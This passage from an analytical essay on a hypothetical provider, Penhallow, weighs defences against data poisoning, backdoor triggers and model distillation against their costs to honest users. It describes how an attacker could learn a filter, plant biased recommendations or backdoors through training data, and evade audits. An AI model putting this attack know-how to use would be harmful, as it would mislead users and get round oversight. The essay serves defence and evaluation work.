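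A provider could accidentally expose its filter. Penhallow, for example, might filter web pages with the same assistant it offers to the public, or sell its spam classifier as a separate product. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which spies break into an AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and fill public code repositories with that kind of material. Outsiders who can query the filter could learn what it lets through without breaking in.

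Penhallow should therefore use a separate model for filtering, and shouldn't tell anyone which pages or ratings it has rejected. The insurer would then have to infer the filter's decisions from the next release, where a failed attack can have several explanations. But secrecy won't help once someone steals or guesses the filter's rules, so Penhallow also has reason to want a defence that works when the attacker knows everything.

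### A guarantee against a fully informed attacker

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence for classifiers against malicious training examples. The defence divides the training data into k separate sets, called shards, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its own content. It trains one model on each shard, and the models vote on every new input. An added example enters only one shard, so it can change only one model's vote.

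Suppose there are 50 models, and 34 vote "pay", 9 vote "refer" and 7 vote for other labels. Each vote that an attacker moves from "pay" to "refer" narrows the gap by two. After 12 poisoned examples the result is at worst 22 to 21, and "pay" still wins. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, the result is safe against

(a − b)/2

added or removed examples, rounded down, or one fewer in some cases where a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one and adding another.

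The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the rule, the models and all the other data. It also covers backdoors planted through the training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. Queries can still show an attacker which inputs to target, because the guarantee varies by input. On a claim where the vote is 24 to 21, it covers only one poisoned training example.

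The main cost is accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data.

| Task | Shards | Accuracy | Changes tolerated on at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
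| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

More shards allow larger margins, but only while the models are good enough to agree. For digits, 3,000 shards gave a better guarantee than 1,200, but for photographs every increase worsened both accuracy and the guarantee. The results are much better if an attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled pictures. With 1,000 shards, the version for this case reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed training labels for half of the test images.

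*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by using each example in several models. But there may not be much left to gain. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, Levine and Feizi's design is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the models learn from data as efficiently as they can.

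Nobody has trained a large language model from scratch in this way, because it would take too many models. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to create a backdoor. Tolerating that many added documents requires a margin of 500 votes, so Penhallow would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. With 500, each model would learn from 0.2 per cent of the text, and all of them would have to run for every token. In free text, the guarantee for a word also assumes that the words before it stay the same, so if an attacker can change an early word, the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the sentence.

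In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the idea to fine-tuning small language models. They divided 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the group of models choose a wrong tool. The group chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. But the time per reply on a single graphics processor rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

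They also split preference data into 20 shards and poisoned a tenth of it, using a published attack aimed at subjects such as Tesla, Starbucks and immigration. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and 5.7 per cent against the group. This may be the most practical use for Penhallow, which could divide its ratings by account so that each of the insurer's accounts influenced only one model. But all the copies start from the same base model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the web text used to train that base model.

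### Comparing versions before release

Whatever gets past these checks may still show up in the finished model, and Penhallow can look for it before release. It should ask the old and new versions the same questions on subjects that someone would pay to influence, such as insurance, loans and medicines, and count how often each version recommends each product. It should switch off web search so that any difference reflects training. Standard benchmarks are a poor test because, as Fendley and colleagues explain, a poisoned model should perform like a clean one on ordinary inputs to avoid suspicion.

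This is the insurer's measurement method, but Penhallow can afford to use it on a much larger scale. Suppose it tests 500 subjects. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 25 would show a difference even if nothing had changed. A threshold of 0.01 per cent for each subject keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent. With 5,000 questions per subject to each version, Penhallow would then have an 87 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recommendations from 50 to 55 per cent. The whole test takes 5 million queries, which would cost $5,000 at Penhallow's list price.

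Penhallow should keep the questions private. An insurer that knew them could aim its pages at customers who phrase things differently, and the test would find nothing. Penhallow must also keep the questions out of the logs it uses for training, or the new model may learn the expected answers.

Comparing each version only with the one before would miss a slow campaign. If the insurer gained 2 points with every release, no single comparison would be likely to raise an alarm, but after five releases it would have gained 10. Penhallow should keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare new versions with that too. A difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack, since the insurer's policy may have become cheaper. The provenance records show which new pages mention the policy, and Penhallow can repeat the last stage of training without those pages to see whether the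 difference disappears.

A secret trigger is much harder to find because none of the test questions will contain it. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a planted preference, a judge noticed something odd in every case, but also in 30 per cent of clean models. The same questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. The insurer's attack is easier to catch than one that uses a trigger, because it has to work on ordinary questions about skiing holidays, which Penhallow can also ask.

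## Weighing the limits against what honest users lose

Of Penhallow's million accounts, 996,500 belong to honest customers, and most measures that slow an attacker also take something from them. Developers lose log-probabilities, people who check the assistant's work can no longer see its reasoning, and customers without the required documents lose access. Outside researchers lose queries they need for audits. Complaints about these losses are easy to find, but few people have measured the harm, so Penhallow has to estimate most of it.

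### Probabilities that developers were using

Suppose a broker uses the assistant to label 10,000 claims "pay" or "refer". The broker accepts labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.9, and sends the other claims to a person. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the labels with a probability of 0.9 are correct. If the assistant returns log-probabilities, the batch takes 10,000 queries and costs $10.

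Without them, the broker has to ask about each claim repeatedly and count the answers. Estimating a probability near 0.9 to within 3 points takes about 384 queries per claim, or $3,840 for the batch. The broker could instead ask about each claim ten times and accept a label that comes up at least nine times. That costs $100, but the broker would still accept a label on about 5 per cent of the claims where the model was only 60 per cent sure. At 500 questions a day, one account would also need 200 days to ask them all. The insurer is affected less, because it measures each topic once and can map all 50 for about $54.

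Developers on OpenAI's forum describe this kind of loss. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer lost log-probabilities when moving to GPT-5 mini and asked for another way to score confidence. The developer in *Evaluate confidence on GPT-5 response* found GPT-5 better than GPT-4 at a task, but it no longer provided a measure of its confidence. In January 2026, another developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities for classification labels came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

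These threads don't show that OpenAI withheld log-probabilities to prevent copying. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from March 2026, GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. This inconsistency looks at least partly like an engineering problem, so Penhallow can't treat OpenAI's interface as evidence that the protection justified what developers lost.

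### Reasoning that users were checking

In 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers had used the raw text to find where the model's logic went wrong. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, one user said they had used it to spot flawed assumptions and improve prompts, and another said they had used it to check that the model was following custom instructions. A third pointed out that customers could no longer check how many reasoning tokens they were paying for. Google accepted the developers' case in the same thread, promised better summaries, and suggested that raw reasoning might one day become a critical requirement for all AI systems.

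At least one test has measured how much a copier loses when a model shows summaries instead of its full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, 8.6 points lower. Without the score of a student that never saw Claude's reasoning, it is unclear how much of the benefit of copying the summaries removed. A copier who rebuilds the missing steps, as Javaheri and colleagues did for mathematics, might also lose less.

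Nobody seems to have measured the users' loss in the same way, though it wouldn't be hard. Penhallow could give two groups of developers the same faulty answers, show one group the full reasoning and the other only summaries, and compare how many faults each group finds.

Other measures against copying cause smaller problems. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's rule against editing earlier parts of a conversation can break legitimate programs that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change tools midway. Developers can keep these programs running by discarding the affected reasoning, but they may then have to pay for significantly more tokens.

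Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. For a customer who has one request wrongly blocked each day, the interrupted work probably matters more than the charge.

Blocking copiers also costs the provider revenue. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. At Fable's output price, a trillion tokens would bring in $50 million, though much of this traffic was probably cheaper. This gives providers a commercial reason to exaggerate what honest users would lose from a defence.

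### People without accepted papers

OpenAI requires an original government document from a supported country to verify someone's identity, and each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a consultant who works for two companies can't verify both. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer failed the check because of a mismatch over the document's language, and staff replied that they couldn't allow a second attempt. The developer could still use existing models but not those that required verification. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complains that the company accepted the document but then refused access without explanation.

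People rarely post on a support forum when a check goes smoothly, so these cases don't give a failure rate. If 1 per cent of honest customers failed the check, checking everyone would shut out 9,965 of them, while checking only the accounts Penhallow's detector had flagged would shut out about 100.

A restriction on some users can cut off everyone if the provider can't tell whom it applies to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted partners. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the government lifted the restriction. The government was concerned about a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, not about copying, but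 a provider would have the same difficulty applying a nationality rule aimed at copiers.

### Researchers whose queries look like an attack

Auditors depend on queries even more than developers do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets an auditor see only a model's outputs. Such access lets the auditor query the system repeatedly and see how it behaves in practice.

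Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than query access. With access to the weights, the gradients and the values the model computes as it runs, an auditor can search for harmful inputs more effectively and investigate why a fault occurs. Fine-tuning the model can also reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Query limits and withheld log-probabilities instead restrict even query access, which is the weakest form.

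Penhallow's daily cap can slow an honest auditor more than an attacker. Suppose a consumer group suspects that Penhallow's assistant favours one insurer. It would ask about the same 50 topics as the insurer in the example, vary the wording in the same way and repeat the survey after each release. The audit and the attack would look alike in Penhallow's logs, and either would take 107 days from one account under the cap. The insurer can finish sooner by opening accounts in false names, which a consumer group that wants to publish its results probably won't do.

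An auditor also risks losing their account partway through an audit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, asks companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from termination. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that companies not be the only judges of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed them to be. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) still found that the terms of many prominent AI tools prohibited or discouraged this kind of research.

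Providers have since given some testers much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes showing government testers how its safeguards work, where they had failed and what scores its classifiers produced. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for people doing defensive security work. Both arrangements partly answer Casper and colleagues' argument. But the company still decides who gets access, and a consumer group with an unwelcome question may have only an ordinary account.

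Penhallow could let an independent body approve auditors and hold their questions. Penhallow would then know which accounts to exempt from its limits, but not what the auditors will ask. It might still give those accounts better answers, so the auditor can test for this by also sending some of the questions from ordinary accounts. As with the copier looking for altered answers, a few hundred questions from each type of account would usually reveal a 10-point difference.

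### Two costs for every measure

To compare measures, Penhallow can estimate two numbers for each one: the loss to honest users, L, and the added cost to a particular attacker, C. It should drop measure A if some measure B satisfies

L(B) ≤ L(A) and C(B) ≥ C(A),

with at least one of the two strictly better. B then protects the model at least as well and costs honest users no more. For example, a provider choosing between antidistillation sampling and a higher temperature has no reason to raise the temperature, which cost the teacher far more accuracy for the same effect on the student.

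The table uses the rival's 28.8 million replies, spread over 25,000 accounts, and the insurer's survey of a single topic.

| Measure | Honest users lose | Added cost to the rival | Added cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold log-probabilities | Confidence scores | Little, if it trains on text | $1.07 |
| Summarise the reasoning | Steps they could check | 8.6 points of student accuracy, in Anthropic's test | None |
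| Raise the price from 0.1 to 1 cent | Nine-tenths of a cent per query | $259,200, if it pays | $9.63 |
| Check every identity | Access, for those who fail | $250,000 at $10 per false identity | None, under its own name |
| Swap one recommendation in ten | One correct recommendation in ten | Some wrong training data | $0.60 at most |

As a defense against the insurer, swapping recommendations harms honest users more than withholding log-probabilities does, and it adds less to the insurer's costs. The harm can be measured in account-points, where one account-point is one percentage point of accuracy lost by one account. With swapping, honest users lose up to 10 × 996,500, or about 10 million account-points. If one honest account in 100 uses log-probabilities, and losing them is as bad as losing 20 points of accuracy, withholding them does harm equal to about 200,000 account-points. Swapping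 would still do more harm even if that estimate were 40 times too low.

Penhallow has to repeat the comparison for each attacker, and should drop a measure only if the alternative is at least as good against all of them. C should be the cost to an attacker who adapts to the measure. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence which overstates its protection can displace better ones and leave a provider worse off than with no defence.

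### One decision for Penhallow

Suppose Penhallow has decided to make its answers less useful as training material and is considering two ways to do it. It could alter every answer slightly, which would lower accuracy by 2 points. Or it could heavily alter only the answers it gives to accounts its detector has flagged, which would lower accuracy for those accounts by 20 points. Of the flagged accounts, 9,965 are honest. The last column shows how many of the replies to copiers become wrong, assuming all hostile accounts send the same number of requests.

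| Choice | Honest accounts affected | Points lost by each | Total account-points | Copiers' replies made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter every answer | 996,500 | 2 | 1,993,000 | 2% |
| Alter answers for flagged accounts | 9,965 | 20 | 199,300 | 19% |

Judged by the totals, Penhallow should choose the second option, because honest users lose a tenth as much and the copiers collect more than nine times as many additional wrong answers. But the totals count 20 points lost by one person the same as 2 points lost by each of ten people. Someone who gets one extra wrong answer in 50 may hardly notice, while someone who gets one in five may buy the wrong policy. If harm grows with the square of the points lost, the two options harm honest users equally, since 2² × 996,500 and 20² × 9,965 both equal 3,986,000. If it grows faster, altering the flagged accounts' answers harms honest users more.

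If Penhallow alters every answer, it can also announce the change so that customers can decide whether to stay, and a copier can't avoid the change by fooling the detector. But a change small enough for everyone to accept may not work. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, weak alterations made no noticeable difference to one of the student models once it had trained further.

The argument for altering answers only for flagged accounts is much weaker if Penhallow doesn't tell those users, because they can't appeal and Penhallow never learns that its detector was wrong. Anthropic faced similar objections in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's help with building advanced AI systems. This safeguard was separate from those against distillation, which openly passed suspicious requests to an older model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*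 (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The harm spread beyond that small share. The same essay describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use the model at all. Most of them might never have received a weakened answer, and a count of account-points would leave out their loss. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

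Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is the best argument for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the provider needs time to make it robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision later. Honest users would therefore see more false alarms, but they could report them. One reader of the essay did so after Fable passed a request about the mathematics in a published paper to the older model. The reader thought the answer was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

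OpenAI's coding tool Codex is a similar case. In February 2026, a paying user noticed slower and different replies, searched the program's logs, and found that an older model was answering (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026)). By April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the product displayed a notice when it switched models over suspected cyber activity, and users had reported dozens of false alarms.

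Even a wrongful ban can do less harm than a hidden alteration if Penhallow lifts the ban quickly. Suppose the assistant normally gets 80 per cent of answers right. A banned customer loses all 80 percentage points, but only while the ban lasts. Averaged over the four months between releases, a three-day ban reduces accuracy by 80 × 3/120, or 2 points. A hidden alteration that lasts the whole period reduces it by 20. The ban does more harm only if it lasts more than 30 days, which can happen where customers have no way to appeal.

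Penhallow's better choice is probably to check flagged accounts for links to one another before it acts. This would still catch about 85 per cent of the hostile accounts, and would leave about 100 honest ones affected. Penhallow should then tell the account holders what it has done. The copiers will learn that they have been caught and will open new accounts. But if Penhallow says nothing, the 100 honest people, each with 20 points at stake, will get bad advice and have no reason to question it.

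### Different access for different people

A provider can also avoid a single rule for everyone by giving people it knows more access. Users in the *Massive Regression* thread proposed this for Gemini's reasoning. One suggested showing it only to paying or identified customers, and another suggested keeping it on the website while removing it from the interface that programs use. Penhallow might set up these tiers:

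| Tier | What it gets | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Finished answers, a short summary of the reasoning, 100 questions a day | Open thousands of accounts, or open them early and wait |
| Verified customer | Longer summaries, the log-probability of each chosen token, 500 questions a day | Steal the login details, resell access or verify a shell company |
| Approved researcher | Full reasoning, more log-probabilities, 500,000 questions per project, no altered answers | Pose as a researcher, or pass the data to a developer |
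| Invited safety tester | Details of the safeguards and classifier scores | Leak what the safeguards miss |

The lowest tier has to be good enough for someone who will never have accepted papers. An attacker who only wants to measure recommendations can use it too, because 1,070 questions take 11 days at 100 a day. Putting log-probabilities in a higher tier therefore does little to stop the insurer, but it gives the broker a way to get them back.

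Verification identifies the person who opened an account, who may not be the person using it. Penhallow can make the higher tiers harder to share by tying some of their benefits to the account. For example, on several recent models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it, so a banned copier can't move harvested conversations to a new account. This will obstruct copiers often and honest users only slightly, since someone who switches between unlinked accounts still gets a reply, though it is slower and may use more tokens.

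The research tier would attract copiers most, because it shows the full reasoning and its members are exempt from most limits. Fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's security research programmes. Penhallow can limit the damage by giving each project a quota based on what an audit needs. Measuring 50 topics to within 1 point takes 480,000 queries, so a quota of 500,000 is enough. A rival that wanted 28.8 million replies would then need 58 approved projects, and an independent body that examined each application would have a good chance of noticing.
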